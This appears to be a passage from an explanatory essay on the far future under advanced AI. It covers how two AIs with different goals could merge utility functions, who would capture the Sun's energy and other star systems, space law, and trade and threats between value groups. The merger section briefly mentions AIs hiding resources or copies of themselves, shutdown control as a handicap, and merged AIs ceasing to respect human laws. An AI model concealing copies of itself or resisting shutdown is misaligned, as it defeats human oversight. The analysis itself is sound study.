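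For example, suppose one AI wants forests and another wants computers, and they are competing for 100 planets and 100 asteroid belts. Each planet can hold three units of forest or one of computers, while each belt can hold one unit of forest or three of computers. If they fight, the war destroys a fifth of these resources, and each AI has an even chance of winning all the rest.

| What the AIs do | Forest AI can expect | Computer AI can expect |
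|---|---|---|
| Fight | 160 | 160 |
| Each take half the planets and half the belts | 200 | 200 |
| Merge with equal weights | 300 | 300 |

The merged AI maximises:

w × forests + (1 − w) × computers

Let w be the weight on forests. If w is 0.5, a planet scores 1.5 as forest and 0.5 as computers, so every planet becomes forest. By the same reasoning, every belt becomes computers. The result is the same for any w between 0.25 and 0.75. If the forest AI were stronger and insisted on 0.8, a belt would score 0.8 as forest and 0.6 as computers, so the merged AI would plant forests everywhere. The computer AI would then get nothing and would rather fight, even with only a 20% chance of winning. The AIs therefore can't just set the weights to match each side's strength. They have to work out what the merged AI would do with the weights before agreeing on them.

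They might also disagree about facts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that fixed weights then leave possible gains unused. To capture them, the merged AI should use each side's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that side's goal, and give more weight over time to the side whose predictions turn out better. The rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) is to multiply each side's weight by the probability that side had given to what the AI observed.

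Suppose the weights start equal, and the forest AI gives an event an 80% chance while the computer AI gives it 40%. If the event happens, the weights become 67% and 33%. If it doesn't, they become 25% and 75%. Each side expects, based on its own forecast, to end up with about 58% on average, so both like the deal. But if five such events in a row happened, the computer AI would be left with only 3%, and it might then wish it could leave.

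A merger could fail for several reasons:

- Either AI might hide some of its resources or a copy of itself.
- The AIs might have no goals that anyone can write as a formula, as seems true of today's models.
- One of them might prefer to gamble. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of an agent that values a giant mind by the square of its size. Half of all matter would give it only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would rather take an even chance of getting everything.
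- People might insist on being able to shut their AI down. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, also by Dai, points out that such an AI could hardly merge with one that nobody can shut down.

An AI could be at a disadvantage if people's control prevents it from merging. Hanson had hoped that humans could live safely off their property in a world of powerful robots, as long as the robots used the same laws with each other as with people. Dai also worries that merged AIs would have less reason to keep those laws, because they would have no disputes among themselves to settle.

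Dai also considered minds that can't build a joint successor but can alter their own goals. They could merge in groups with the help of a trusted third party. Once only two groups remained, there might be no third party left to help them merge, and the world could end up with two powers instead of one.

### Who would get the Sun's energy

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country that collected the rest could build an economy far larger than everyone else's, even if it had never outgrown them on Earth. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources, and leaves the answer open.

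A short head start could let one country claim most of the resources in space if machines there can build more machines. Suppose two countries' machines double in number every year, and one country starts three years earlier. It will always have eight times as many machines as the other, so it will have claimed about 89% of the resources by the time they run out. If the machines double every month, a three-month head start has the same effect. However, other countries could foresee this and threaten to attack while they were still strong. The leader might have to share the resources or promise convincingly to leave those countries alone.

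Claiming resources in space could make a country's lead permanent, even if countries claimed them only in proportion to their output. A country that temporarily produced 90% of the world's output could take 90% of the solar system, and would still own it after the others caught up technologically. *How to make the future better* therefore suggests delaying large-scale space mining and settlement, to keep more options open.

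Space law doesn't settle who could take what. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, forbids countries to claim any part of space as territory. It also makes them responsible for what their companies do there. But it doesn't make clear who owns metal that a company digs out of an asteroid. A US law from 2015 lets American citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind", but the United States, Russia and China haven't joined it.

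The 1967 Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight one country may collect. A country could surround the Sun with solar panels and argue that it was using space without claiming territory. Others could demand consultations about harmful interference, but no court or police force could make it stop, and the country could leave the treaty with a year's notice.

Most resources are outside the solar system. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them forever. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever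 had the best rockets.

Distance would make agreements difficult after groups had spread through space. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which is 110 million light-years across. Representatives sent as radio signals from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to return. Nobody could easily check whether a distant galaxy was obeying. Tomasik therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide space before the first spacecraft leave, or to send the same mixture of groups everywhere so that they could check one another locally. He also doubts that AIs could keep the same goals for billions of years while they learned and changed.

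### Trade between groups with different values

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether such a division could lead to a future almost as good as possible. They don't expect most people to end up with the same values, even with superintelligent advisers, because people who start with different intuitions and reason differently can move further apart. They have more hope for trade.

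Suppose most people want comfortable, free and varied lives, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also create what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could fill a world with people who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligence could help groups find and enforce such deals.

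Trade helps much less when several groups always want more. For a group with linear values, twice the resources are always twice as good, so it has no surplus that it values less than the rest. Similar groups may have the least to trade. For example, two religions that want to fill space with temples to different gods would each gain more from trading with environmentalists than with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic values, such people will make up about one in 100 of all people with linear values. If the best values are linear and don't combine well with others, trade might therefore leave most of the possible value unrealized.

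Threats could do more damage. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gave her some of his resources. Bob would lose whether he gave in or refused. Forethought expects advanced AI to let people make commitments they can't take back, which would make contracts reliable but could also make threats more believable.

Carrying out even a few threats could spoil the future. If 99% of resources produced happiness, 1% produced suffering, and a unit of suffering counted 100 times as much as a unit of happiness, the total would be slightly below zero. The next table simplifies Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusions about whether trade would lead to a nearly ideal future.

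| Which view of value is correct | If people carry out some threats | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Value levels off, and harms don't count much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Value levels off, and harms count much more | Unlikely | More likely |
| Value levels off, with separate totals for goods and harms | Unlikely | More likely |
| Value keeps rising with resources | Unlikely, unless the view combines well with others | Unlikely, unless the view combines well with others |

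Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. They think a singleton might be able to ban threats, but they aren't sure that every group would accept such a law or that it would last. A dictatorship would remove most of the benefits of trade, because few views would be held by anyone with resources to trade. Democracy wouldn't automatically preserve those benefits either, since a majority could ban things that only a minority valued.

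The timing of a deal also matters. People who are still fairly poor might trade distant galaxies for health, safety and a comfortable life. Once they had those, they might want the galaxies too, and a small group with unusual values would find it much harder to buy them. But an early deal would reflect how power happened to be divided at the time and bind people who had barely begun to think about what they wanted from space.
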